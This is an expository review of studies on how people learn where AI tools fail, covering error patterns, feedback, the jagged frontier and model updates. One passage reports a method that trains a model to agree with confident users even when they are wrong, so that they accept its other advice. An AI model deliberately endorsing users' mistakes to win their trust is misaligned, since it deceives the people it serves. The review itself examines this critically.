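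An error pattern that seems strange to people is not necessarily hard to learn. In Anthis and colleagues' study of a diagram tool, the tool failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. The diagrams appeared in roughly ascending or descending order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to see. Bids were nearly the same, averaging 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones.

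Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two patterns were about equally noticeable. They distinguish between how well a tool's abilities match what people expect and how certain people are of what it can do. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, but users know exactly what to expect from it. On this account, unfamiliar errors take more examples to learn but stop being a problem once people know them. The StarCraft players who rejected correct explanations are a reason to doubt that this always happens. Bids cannot settle the question, and Anthis and colleagues propose experiments that vary how easy the pattern is to learn.

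Some AIs may not have a pattern of errors that a user could learn. Before turning to StarCraft, the DARPA team trained an AI to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player travels around a board and avoids enemies. The AI could usually finish most of the first level, and it seemed to dodge enemies on purpose. But when the researchers removed the enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score fell sharply. They concluded that it had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met. A short description of its errors, such as "it fails in unfamiliar situations", would not help a user much, because the altered boards were no harder for a person and nothing about them showed that they would be unfamiliar to the AI.

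### Choosing and training models for learnable errors

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between two about equally accurate models pick the one whose errors follow a cleaner rule. If that model is slightly less accurate, developers have to estimate how many more mistakes users will make with the other. Bansal and colleagues also suggest removing features that neither the model nor the user needs, and keeping errors in the same places when a model changes. A tool that recorded the errors a user had seen might help people cope with a more complicated error boundary.

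This advice is difficult to apply because the goals can conflict. A simpler boundary may be noisier, and the experiments do not show how much noise is worth accepting to remove one conjunction. Developers would also need to measure parsimony in a real model, where no experimenter has set the rule for when it fails. Bansal and colleagues mention earlier work that used decision trees, which split cases by one feature at a time, to describe a model's errors for its developers. A developer could fit such a tree to each candidate model's errors and compare the trees' sizes, provided that the trees used features that users can see.

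Training a model to have learnable errors is harder still. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on the joint payoff of user and system, but did not try to make the errors fit a short rule. Their simulated user relies only on the classifier's confidence, accepting any output above a threshold and solving the other cases alone. In their main experiments, a correct decision earns 1 and a mistake loses 1. The user is always right when working alone, but the effort subtracts 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.75. Below it, a case is worth 0.5 whatever the classifier predicts. Above it, a case is worth 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right answer.

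Raising p from 0.70 to 0.74 therefore adds no value, while raising it to 0.80 increases the value of the case from 0.5 to 0.6. Training on this payoff sacrifices accuracy on uncertain cases to raise p above the threshold in more cases. If it works, the errors become concentrated in cases the user would have solved alone anyway. The user then only needs to know that the system is unreliable when its confidence is low.

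The new training did not always work. On one set of credit records, the simple classifier learned to be uncertain about everything, so the user had to decide every case and the payoff was 0.50. This was slightly better than the expected payoff of 0.487 under ordinary training, which is calculated from the classifier's own probabilities. But the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions had been 0.575 under ordinary training, so the new training had made a useful classifier useless. To check whether such mismatches arose because training had become stuck on a poor solution, Bansal and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on smaller versions of the data, with only two features, and found the same problem.

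Bansal and colleagues also describe how to replace the confidence threshold with a richer mental model. Tesla drivers, for instance, may learn to override Autopilot depending on the road, the weather and the glare of the sun. A developer could train the system to do well in the conditions where drivers rely on it, and give less weight to the others. This would fit the AI's errors to what users already believe, instead of making users learn them. Bansal and colleagues did not test this approach, and they expected it to be even harder to optimize.

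Later work trains models using more realistic assumptions about people. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin) assumes that people keep their own answer when their confidence in it is above a threshold and otherwise accept the AI's, and adjusts the model to that behaviour. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) adds that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. In its formula, if an AI disagrees with a person on 30 percent of the cases where the person is confident, the person will accept its advice on only 70 percent of the cases where they are unsure.

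A single model that helps most with a person's uncertain cases may often contradict them on the cases they feel sure about, and they will then ignore much of its help. Amin and colleagues therefore train two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to be accurate where they are not. A routing rule chooses which one gives advice. In a test based on data about real people's accuracy and confidence in classifying images, the pair raised team accuracy by up to 9 percent over a standard model and 6 percent over a single model trained for the team. The test used a formula to calculate how people would respond to the advice and did not involve live users.

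The gain comes from making people more willing to accept advice, and they learn nothing about where the AI fails. When a person is confident and wrong, the first model is supposed to agree with the mistake. Users who found this out would have good reason to stop treating agreement as a sign that the AI is reliable, but the method depends on them treating it that way.

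## What do users learn from seeing an AI succeed and fail?

In one round of the assembly-line game, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. Bansal and colleagues traced how one player worked this out. The player accepted a wrong recommendation for a small red circle, lost 16 cents and began to override Marvin on small red circles. The player then lost money several more times on small blue circles before overriding Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, about 45 boxes into the game, the player seemed to realize that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour, and made the best choice from then on. Bansal and colleagues inferred these rules from the player's choices, since the player never stated them.

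For much of the game, the player's mental model was over-fitted, meaning that it left out some of the cases where the AI fails. An over-generalised mental model treats some cases that the AI gets right as failures, as when a player distrusts Marvin on all small boxes. A mental model can have both faults. For example, a player who decided after the first loss that Marvin fails on red boxes would reject good recommendations for red squares and accept bad ones for small blue circles.

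If Marvin's errors follow a single conjunction, seven rules could explain a failure on a small red circle, from "red" alone to "small and red and circular". A failure on a small blue circle rules out the four that mention red. To settle on "small and circular", the player also has to see Marvin succeed on a small square, which rules out "small", and on a large circle, which rules out "circular". Players can thus use failures to correct an over-fitted mental model and successes to correct an over-generalised one. These two failures and two successes would have been enough for someone who remembered them all and drew every inference, but this player needed about 45 boxes.

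### Strengths and weaknesses across topics

Marvin's errors depended on features that players could see on each box. Kelly and colleagues tested whether people can learn more broadly which topics an AI is good at. In their January 2023 trivia experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 questions, with four sets on each of four topics. They estimated their own scores and those of a partner, either an AI or another person. Two-thirds saw both true scores after each set.

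To match the AI and human partners on accuracy, the researchers used the five best and five worst scorers from a pilot study as the human partners, then chose language models with similar accuracy in each topic. Any difference in how participants rated the AI and human partners therefore had to come from their beliefs about AI.

Participants who never saw the true scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and other people only 0.8 points above. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they also lowered their estimates for other people, but they lowered their estimates for the AI much less.

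Feedback changed these estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, participants rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person. For low scorers, the gap was about 0.2 points. Today's language models would easily beat most people at trivia, so expecting more of an AI than of a person would now often be correct.

To find out whether participants thought of the AI as having one general ability or several, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method for separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on

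θ = a − d,

where a is ability and d is difficulty. A student with ability 2 should do well on a test of difficulty 1, where θ is 1, and badly on a test of difficulty 3, where θ is −1. Kelly and colleagues applied the model to the scores that participants expected their partners to get, so a became the ability a participant believed the partner had. One version of the model gave each partner a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each topic.

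They fitted both versions to the earlier sets and used them to predict each participant's estimates for the last four. For AI partners, the four-ability version gave participants' actual estimates a geometric mean probability of about 18 percent, compared with 16 percent for the one-ability version and 8 percent for a blind guess among the 13 possible scores. Participants therefore distinguished between topics, but the one-ability version predicted their estimates almost as well.

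Participants' beliefs about each topic were also inaccurate. Those with a low-scoring AI began by underestimating it on mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, including the two that were already too low. In the last round, their estimates still clustered around the AI's overall average. Someone with these beliefs would use the AI too little on its best topic and too much on its worst.

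Some clustering is reasonable, since participants had seen only three scores per topic before their last estimates. But they expected an AI's scores to rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's, although the true patterns were nearly the same for both.

People had similar trouble with an AI called WordBot, which gives one-word hints in a guessing game. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) found that 35 percent of WordBot's hints about places were bad, compared with 11 percent of its hints about food. Yet the less successful half of the 89 players rated its knowledge of the two subjects the same on average, and the more successful half rated them only slightly differently. Players who had ten rounds did not understand WordBot significantly better than those who had five. Players who won more often did understand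 it better, but it is unclear whether their understanding was a cause or a result of winning.

### First impressions

The order in which people see an AI's successes and failures can affect what they believe about it, even if the totals are the same. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects and spiders with labels that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, while others saw all the wrong ones first.

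The order in which people saw correct and incorrect labels mattered to those who had studied entomology. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust, which fell as they saw errors. Those who saw the errors first had low trust from the start and barely raised it. One of them noticed that the system had improved but still distrusted it because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Novices trusted the system in both orders and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognize many of the errors.

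Part of the difference among the experts could arise without any bias. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures, based on everything they had seen so far. Averaged over the eight ratings, the share of correct labels seen so far was 80 percent when the correct labels came first and 17 percent when the errors came first, so even an unbiased observer would have reported very different average trust in the two orders. The experts' accuracy estimates at the end are better evidence of bias, because they still depended on the order even though everyone had by then seen the same 40 labels.

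Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied what people learn about an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses. Their 110 participants used an AI to search cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. The AI recognized some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Participants who started with rules that exposed its weaknesses made fewer mistakes in the task but underestimated its strengths. Those who started with rules that showed its strengths estimated them more accurately but made more mistakes.

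Neither order taught people to predict the AI's output for a particular picture. Their predictions were right about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Order had a modest effect on mistakes, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation between participants.

Larger experiments suggest that order often matters even less. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, had 713 people review boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around faces in blurred photographs, and move any that were misplaced. In the first experiment, the AI was right 60 percent of the time overall, but for some participants it improved from 40 to 80 percent halfway through, and for others declined from 80 to 40 percent. The order had a small effect on how closely participants agreed with the AI, and none on how accurate or trustworthy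 they thought it was. In the second experiment, the change came between two sessions, and the effect on agreement disappeared too.

These participants could usually see where the face was, and they saw a mix of correct and incorrect boxes from the start. The entomologists saw about 20 errors in a row before any correct label, which rarely happens in practice. First impressions may matter most after a run of errors like that, or when people choose what to look at next and can avoid whatever disappointed them.

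### Finding the cause of a bad result

Users can learn from outcome feedback that something went wrong, but they may still have to find the error. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people English machine translations of spoken French. For each passage, participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and another AI then used the resulting text to answer a question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence sent to the professional, while a wrong answer lost 6 points.

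Over 16 passages, participants on average earned more and made fewer unnecessary requests. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. Those with only basic French did not get better at finding the bad sentences and tended to request more retranslations to avoid the penalty. Everyone got the same feedback on the answers, but people who understood little French had trouble tracing a wrong answer to a particular sentence.

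Participants were best at noticing incomplete or unnatural translations. They had the most difficulty noticing errors related to the topic, even though the system translated sports passages worse than science passages. Each language group had only 13 to 18 people, so the exact differences between the groups are uncertain. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how the scoring worked.

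When people cannot judge the answers themselves and get no feedback, they may not notice that an AI is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

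Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely much more on the helpful model than on the unhelpful one. The helpful model persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the helpful model and 48 percent for the unhelpful one, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of errors.

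The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In a separate test, people answered only 47 percent of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Someone asking a chatbot about their own job would have a better chance of catching a mistake. The experiment also tested whether people could recognize a model that was wrong every time, which should be much easier than learning which answers are wrong when a model is only sometimes wrong.

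### Overriding the AI can hide its successes

Jones and colleagues showed participants the right answer whether or not they had accepted the model's advice. Often, though, users learn whether the AI was right only if they accept its output. With Marvin, for example, overriding pays nothing whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so a player who watched only the score would never find out whether overriding had been necessary.

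The doctor with the readmission classifier can face the same problem. Suppose the doctor provides extra care against the classifier's recommendation, and the patient stays well. The doctor cannot tell whether the patient was at low risk, as the classifier predicted, or whether the extra care prevented a readmission.

One-sided feedback makes over-generalised mental models especially persistent. A player who wrongly trusts Marvin on small blue circles soon loses money and has a reason to reconsider, but one who overrides Marvin on every small box forgoes 4 cents on each small square without ever seeing a loss. A user who stops accepting the AI's outputs also stops seeing its successes, so early failures could have lasting effects.

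The remedy is to accept an output occasionally as a test. Suppose a player thinks Marvin is equally likely to be always right or always wrong on small squares. Accepting one recommendation loses an average of 6 cents, since 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 16 = −6. But if Marvin is right, the player can earn 4 cents on every later small square. With n small squares left after the test, this is worth an average of 0.5 × 4 × n = 2n cents, so the test pays off if n is greater than three. A doctor running the same test would risk a patient's health, and would need many patients because the classifier is right for some patients in a group and wrong for others.

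### How much feedback people get in ordinary use

Outside of studies, chatbot users are rarely told which answers were wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for signs that users noticed failures in 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, drawn from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. An AI annotator labeled 63 percent of the conversations as containing some kind of failure, such as a false statement or an answer that missed the user's goal. In 79 percent of the conversations with failures, the user showed no sign of noticing, and in another 9 percent the user reacted to some problems but not others.

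Users who don't react to a failure may still have noticed it. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never responded to the answer. Someone who saw that the answer was useless and closed the page would look the same as someone who believed it. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaining. In conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50 percent. Users may also discover an error later, for example when they run the code.

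A user who complains may also be wrong about what caused the failure. The failure labels are uncertain too. Two AI annotators agreed on 94 percent of them in a test sample, but both worked from the same conversation summaries, and neither could know what the user was thinking.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from about 42 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether people would notice the failures. The lower failure rate does give users fewer errors to learn from. At a rate of 10 percent instead of 42 percent, a user needs about four times as many conversations to encounter the same number of failures.

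Skilled users seem to react to failures more often. Potts and Sudhof's *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) used AI annotators to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The most fluent users ran into failures in 64 percent of their conversations, compared with 24 percent for the least fluent. But only 22 percent of the most fluent users' failures were invisible, meaning that the user did not visibly react, compared with 86 percent for the least fluent. The most fluent users therefore had about 14 invisible failures per 100 conversations, and the least fluent had about 21.

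The fluent users probably had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. After adjusting for difficulty and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that fluency was associated with both more success and more visible failures.

The link between fluency and visible failures is partly built into the measure. The annotator counted repeatedly refining a request as a sign of fluency, and passively accepting answers as a sign of lacking it. People who challenge the AI will therefore tend to count as fluent, and their failures will tend to count as visible. The comparison shows that some people correct the AI much more than others do, but not that they can predict where it will fail next.

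It is also unclear whether people become more fluent with use. The share of conversations rated highly fluent stayed very low throughout the 27 months, while the share in the lowest group rose. But Potts and Sudhof sampled separate conversations each month instead of following the same people, so new users may have replaced experienced ones. The controlled experiments do not resolve this because people used each AI only briefly, for five conversations in Jones and colleagues' study and 16 passages in Han and colleagues'.

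## How do people guess where a general-purpose AI will fail?

A doctor who uses a classifier to predict readmission asks it the same question about every patient, so its past successes and failures come from cases like the next one. Someone using a language model may ask for a translation, then a tax calculation, then a birthday poem. Nobody can try every task, and some tasks come up only once, so users have to infer how the model will do on one task from how it did on others. They often go by how hard the task would be for a person.

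### The jagged frontier

How hard people find a task can be a poor guide to where an AI will fail, because a task that is easy for a person may be hard for an AI, and the reverse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) call the limit of what AI can usefully do a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that look equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, even within the same project. The phrase dates from a September 2023 working paper.

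In an experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. On 18 tasks in developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. Another task, on brand strategy, required them to combine spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard's summary of the study, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent reached the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also had the overview.

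These people were working in their own field, and a lesson in prompting didn't protect them. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand task because GPT-4 would do badly on it, so the result shows how much a misjudgement can hurt people's work, not how often they make one. Their frontier also divides tasks by whether people do better with the AI, which is slightly different from whether the AI makes errors, because a wrong draft can still help someone who spots the mistake.

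In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) calculates how much value users lose by not knowing which tasks an AI does reliably. In the model, U(x) is the value of accepting the AI's output on task x. A user who accepts every output gets the average of U(x). A user who knows how reliable the AI is on each task accepts only when U(x) is at least zero, and gets the average of max(U(x), 0). The loss from relying on the AI blindly is the difference between these two averages.

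Under the assembly-line payoffs, a user gains 4 cents for accepting a correct output and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Suppose three kinds of task are equally common, and a model is right on 95, 85 and 60 percent of them, respectively. Accepting its output then earns an average of 3 cents, 1 cent and −4 cents. A user who accepts everything averages zero, while one who declines the third kind averages about 1.3 cents per task.

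AI has improved a lot since GPT-4, but its abilities are still uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI now outperforms human experts on a broad range of well-specified tasks, while people are still more reliable over long tasks and better at judging how confident to be.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use the answers they have seen from a model to predict how it will do on new questions. They call this the human generalization function. It can be written b(new | seen), the probability a person gives to the model answering a new question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

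In one survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. They were never told which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of test questions for language models, and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers didn't change anyone's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used its predictions to choose most of the later questions. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

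The changes followed a pattern. Given a pair that changed beliefs and a pair that did not, BERT correctly distinguished them 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's average predicted probability that an answer would change beliefs about another question was 0.46 for wrong answers and 0.32 for right ones. Both figures are estimates for 10,000 random pairs, not rates observed in the survey. The gap between them is more informative than their size, because BERT was trained on data with an unusually large share of belief changes.

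BERT's predictions for individual pairs of questions suggest that people consider both subject and difficulty when they generalise from one answer to another. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their beliefs about arithmetic. A correct answer to a basic question about colours would tell people little about a model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer would probably make them doubt it.

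Other experiments found that expectations spread more widely. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who moved to a new task with an AI carried over expectations from the previous task, as if the AI had one general level of ability. Similarly, in the trivia experiment of Kelly and colleagues, people's estimates for different topics moved together. The survey may have found less spread because its participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer. A person who spends an hour with one assistant can form an overall impression from many answers, even if no single answer would have changed their belief about an unrelated topic.

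People can also form an impression of an AI before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an account of how difficulty enters these guesses. They suppose that people think of an AI as having a certain ability, and of each task as having a certain difficulty. The difficulty people perceive is a mixture:

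perceived difficulty = w × (difficulty for people) + (1 − w) × (difficulty for the AI).

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for users' tendency to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. The parameter w measures this tendency, from 0 for a user who sees the AI's difficulties correctly to 1 for a user who assumes they match people's.

The experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of them and failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty. A current model would solve nearly all of these problems, so this pattern is out of date. It was useful for the experiment because a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether this model would fail it.

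The 911 participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, putting its chance of success at around 90 percent on the easiest and 65 percent on the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Another 222 people made predictions about a randomly chosen person instead, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. But the tenth of that group who thought most highly of the person gave estimates that fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT. People seem to have pictured the AI as a person who is very good at mathematics.

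Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's results and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. They lost more confidence after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply a gap of about 13 percentage points between hard and easy successes, but only about 5 points between easy and hard failures. Part of the larger gap may arise because a solved hard problem resembles the one participants were predicting.

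If people still reason this way, each time a new model does something difficult, they will expect more of it on simpler work, which may be more than it can do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used an easy and a difficult version of 12 kinds of task and found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

People also judge an AI by whether a person could have made the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that responds to each question by picking from a set of answers the site's staff have checked. When Dewey errs, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but only the first is an understandable mix-up.

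In one experiment, 905 parents or expectant parents saw three helpful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For some parents the useless answers were understandable errors, and for others they were absurd errors that separate raters had found equally useless. Absurd errors lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80 percent more than understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who had seen absurd errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Far fewer went on to use the chatbot, about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other, so the difference in use is less certain. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so parents who dismissed it after an absurd mistake gave up a good source of advice.

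People can also project their own sense of a task's purpose onto an AI. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated AI that marked everyone it detected near railway tracks. Their ratings depended on how easy the people it missed were to see, but depended most on where those people were in relation to the tracks. Participants apparently judged the AI partly as they would judge a train driver, even though Müller had told them explicitly that it only had to detect people and could not assess danger.

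### Why errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids

Anthis and colleagues expected the same reaction in their study of the diagram tool. They thought errors on simple diagrams would make the tool seem unpredictable, so cautious people would pay less to use it. But people bid almost as much after failures on simple diagrams as after failures on complex ones, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

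The number of results each person saw helps reconcile the two studies. Dreyfuss and Raux showed one, while Anthis and colleagues showed ten. Anyone who saw the diagram tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. If people assume the tool finds the same tasks hard as humans do, the failures greatly lower their opinion of it, but the successes greatly raise it.

These effects can cancel exactly. For example, suppose a strong AI solves an easy task 90 percent of the time and a hard one 50 percent of the time, while a weak AI solves the easy task 75 percent of the time and the hard one 25 percent of the time.

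| What the user sees | Probability with the strong AI | Probability with the weak AI | Weak ÷ strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task failed | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Hard task failed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Easy task failed, hard task solved | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |
| Easy task solved, hard task failed | 0.45 | 0.5625 | 1.25 |

The similar bids in the two conditions don't show that people had stopped expecting an AI to find the same tasks hard as they do. Someone who fully held that expectation could have bid the same amount in both. A user who sees only one failure should think worse of the AI if the task was easy. But if the user sees the AI attempt an easy task and a hard one, and it fails one of them, they should reach the same conclusion whichever it failed. The same is true of ten tasks in the simplest form of item response theory, where the estimate of ability depends only on how many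 tasks the AI solved.

The studies also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for the probability of success on a particular problem, whereas Anthis and colleagues used bids, which also depend on how willing someone is to gamble. Anthis and colleagues did find that errors on easy diagrams lowered bids more than errors on hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool had failed five times in ten. That analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. People who follow AI news may already know that models can fail at simple things.

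Anthis and colleagues' explanation is that people could see the tool's frontier clearly, even when it did not fit their expectations, because all the errors came at one end of an orderly series. Chatbot users don't see errors arranged this way, because their tasks come in whatever order their work requires, and the errors may also be unexpected. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot use, with errors that occur at random or depend on a detail that is easy to miss, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect an unclear frontier to reduce reliance more than a clear but unexpected one.

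### How a better model can be used worse

Wrong guesses about an AI matter most when people use them to decide whether a person or the AI should do a task. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

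In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 59 participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. Another 58 saw a "black box" described without human terms. At the end, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent chose the best policy, compared with 73 percent in the black-box group. In an earlier run with 309 people, participants were also less likely to give the black box every problem, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that run had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the later run they labelled the problems as grade school or high school level.

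In their theory, someone who projects completely never settles on a mixture, because they assume that an AI that beats people on hard problems is more able and so must beat them on easy ones too. More than half the participants who worked with Morgan did choose the mixture, so most people projected only partially. Giving everything to the AI was also a fairly small mistake here. On ten problems of each kind, it would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy. Giving everything to people would be much worse, solving 10.1, and a person who never uses an AI gets no evidence that could correct that choice.

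Depending on where an AI fails, the harm from trusting it too widely can outweigh its advantages. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model learns to give it only arithmetic. A user who sees the better model handle multivariable calculus concludes that it can do all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

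With 100 questions of each kind, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The better model's accuracy in use is only 67 percent, although it can answer everything the weaker one can. Whether its user is worse off depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs as much as a right answer earns, both users end up with the same total, but with the payoffs of the assembly-line game, the first gains 400 cents and the second loses 800.

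To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with the beliefs people would have formed about them, as estimated by BERT. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the estimated belief that the answer will be right, each question scores

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The result is scaled to between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. Each value of α corresponds to a user who accepts an output only if its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). The scores of three of the models show the pattern.

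| Threshold for accepting an output | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at a threshold of 50 percent and worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

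The evidence for this reversal is thin. GPT-4 still had the best score at a threshold of 90 percent, and at 99 percent all eight models were within 0.013 of each other. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and at 99 percent almost all the weight falls on the questions the model got wrong. The score at that threshold is roughly the average probability that people gave to the model being wrong on those questions. People would therefore have given both GPT-4's and Alpaca's wrong answers a slightly over 60 percent chance of being right. By this estimate, they were about equally bad at foreseeing the errors of a strong model and a weak one.

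Someone who insisted on 99 percent certainty would rarely use a model on questions where they thought it 60 percent likely to be right. The score still counts those beliefs, so it does not measure what that user would lose. BERT learned from judgements about unnamed models, so its estimates leave out anything people knew about GPT-4 by reputation.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in theory how a better AI could lower its user's output. In the paper's model, a worker divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, the worker can spend less effort on each project and take on more of them. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort per project too far, and over some range of AI size, the errors this lets through outweigh the AI's improvement. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits as it improves, but more slowly.

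Qi and Wang did not test this on people, but they cite an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers in the experiment expected AI tools to make them more than 20 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer with the tools, and afterwards still believed they had saved time. The tools dated from early 2025, and the experiment measured speed rather than whether the programmers knew which tasks the tools would get wrong.

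## What happens when an update moves the errors?

Users learn about the errors of one version of an AI system, but developers keep replacing versions, often for good reason. A new records system or a change in the local population can make a hospital's classifier less accurate, as Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, and retraining on newer data can restore its accuracy. But the new version may fail on cases where users have learned to accept the system's output without checking it.

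### A better classifier and a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a readmission classifier that is right for 95 percent of patients. After a year, a doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right for 98 percent of patients overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

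Suppose the old classifier is right for 950 of 1,000 patients. The doctor knows which 50 it gets wrong, none of them elderly, and decides those cases correctly without it, so every final decision is right. The updated classifier is right for 980, but its 20 errors are all among the 200 elderly patients, whose scores the doctor has stopped checking. The doctor still decides the 50 old cases without the classifier, which now gets them right, and accepts its 20 new errors. The team's accuracy therefore falls from 100 to 98 percent, even though the classifier's rises from 95 to 98 percent.

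The table applies the earlier stakes of 4 points gained or 16 lost for each output accepted.

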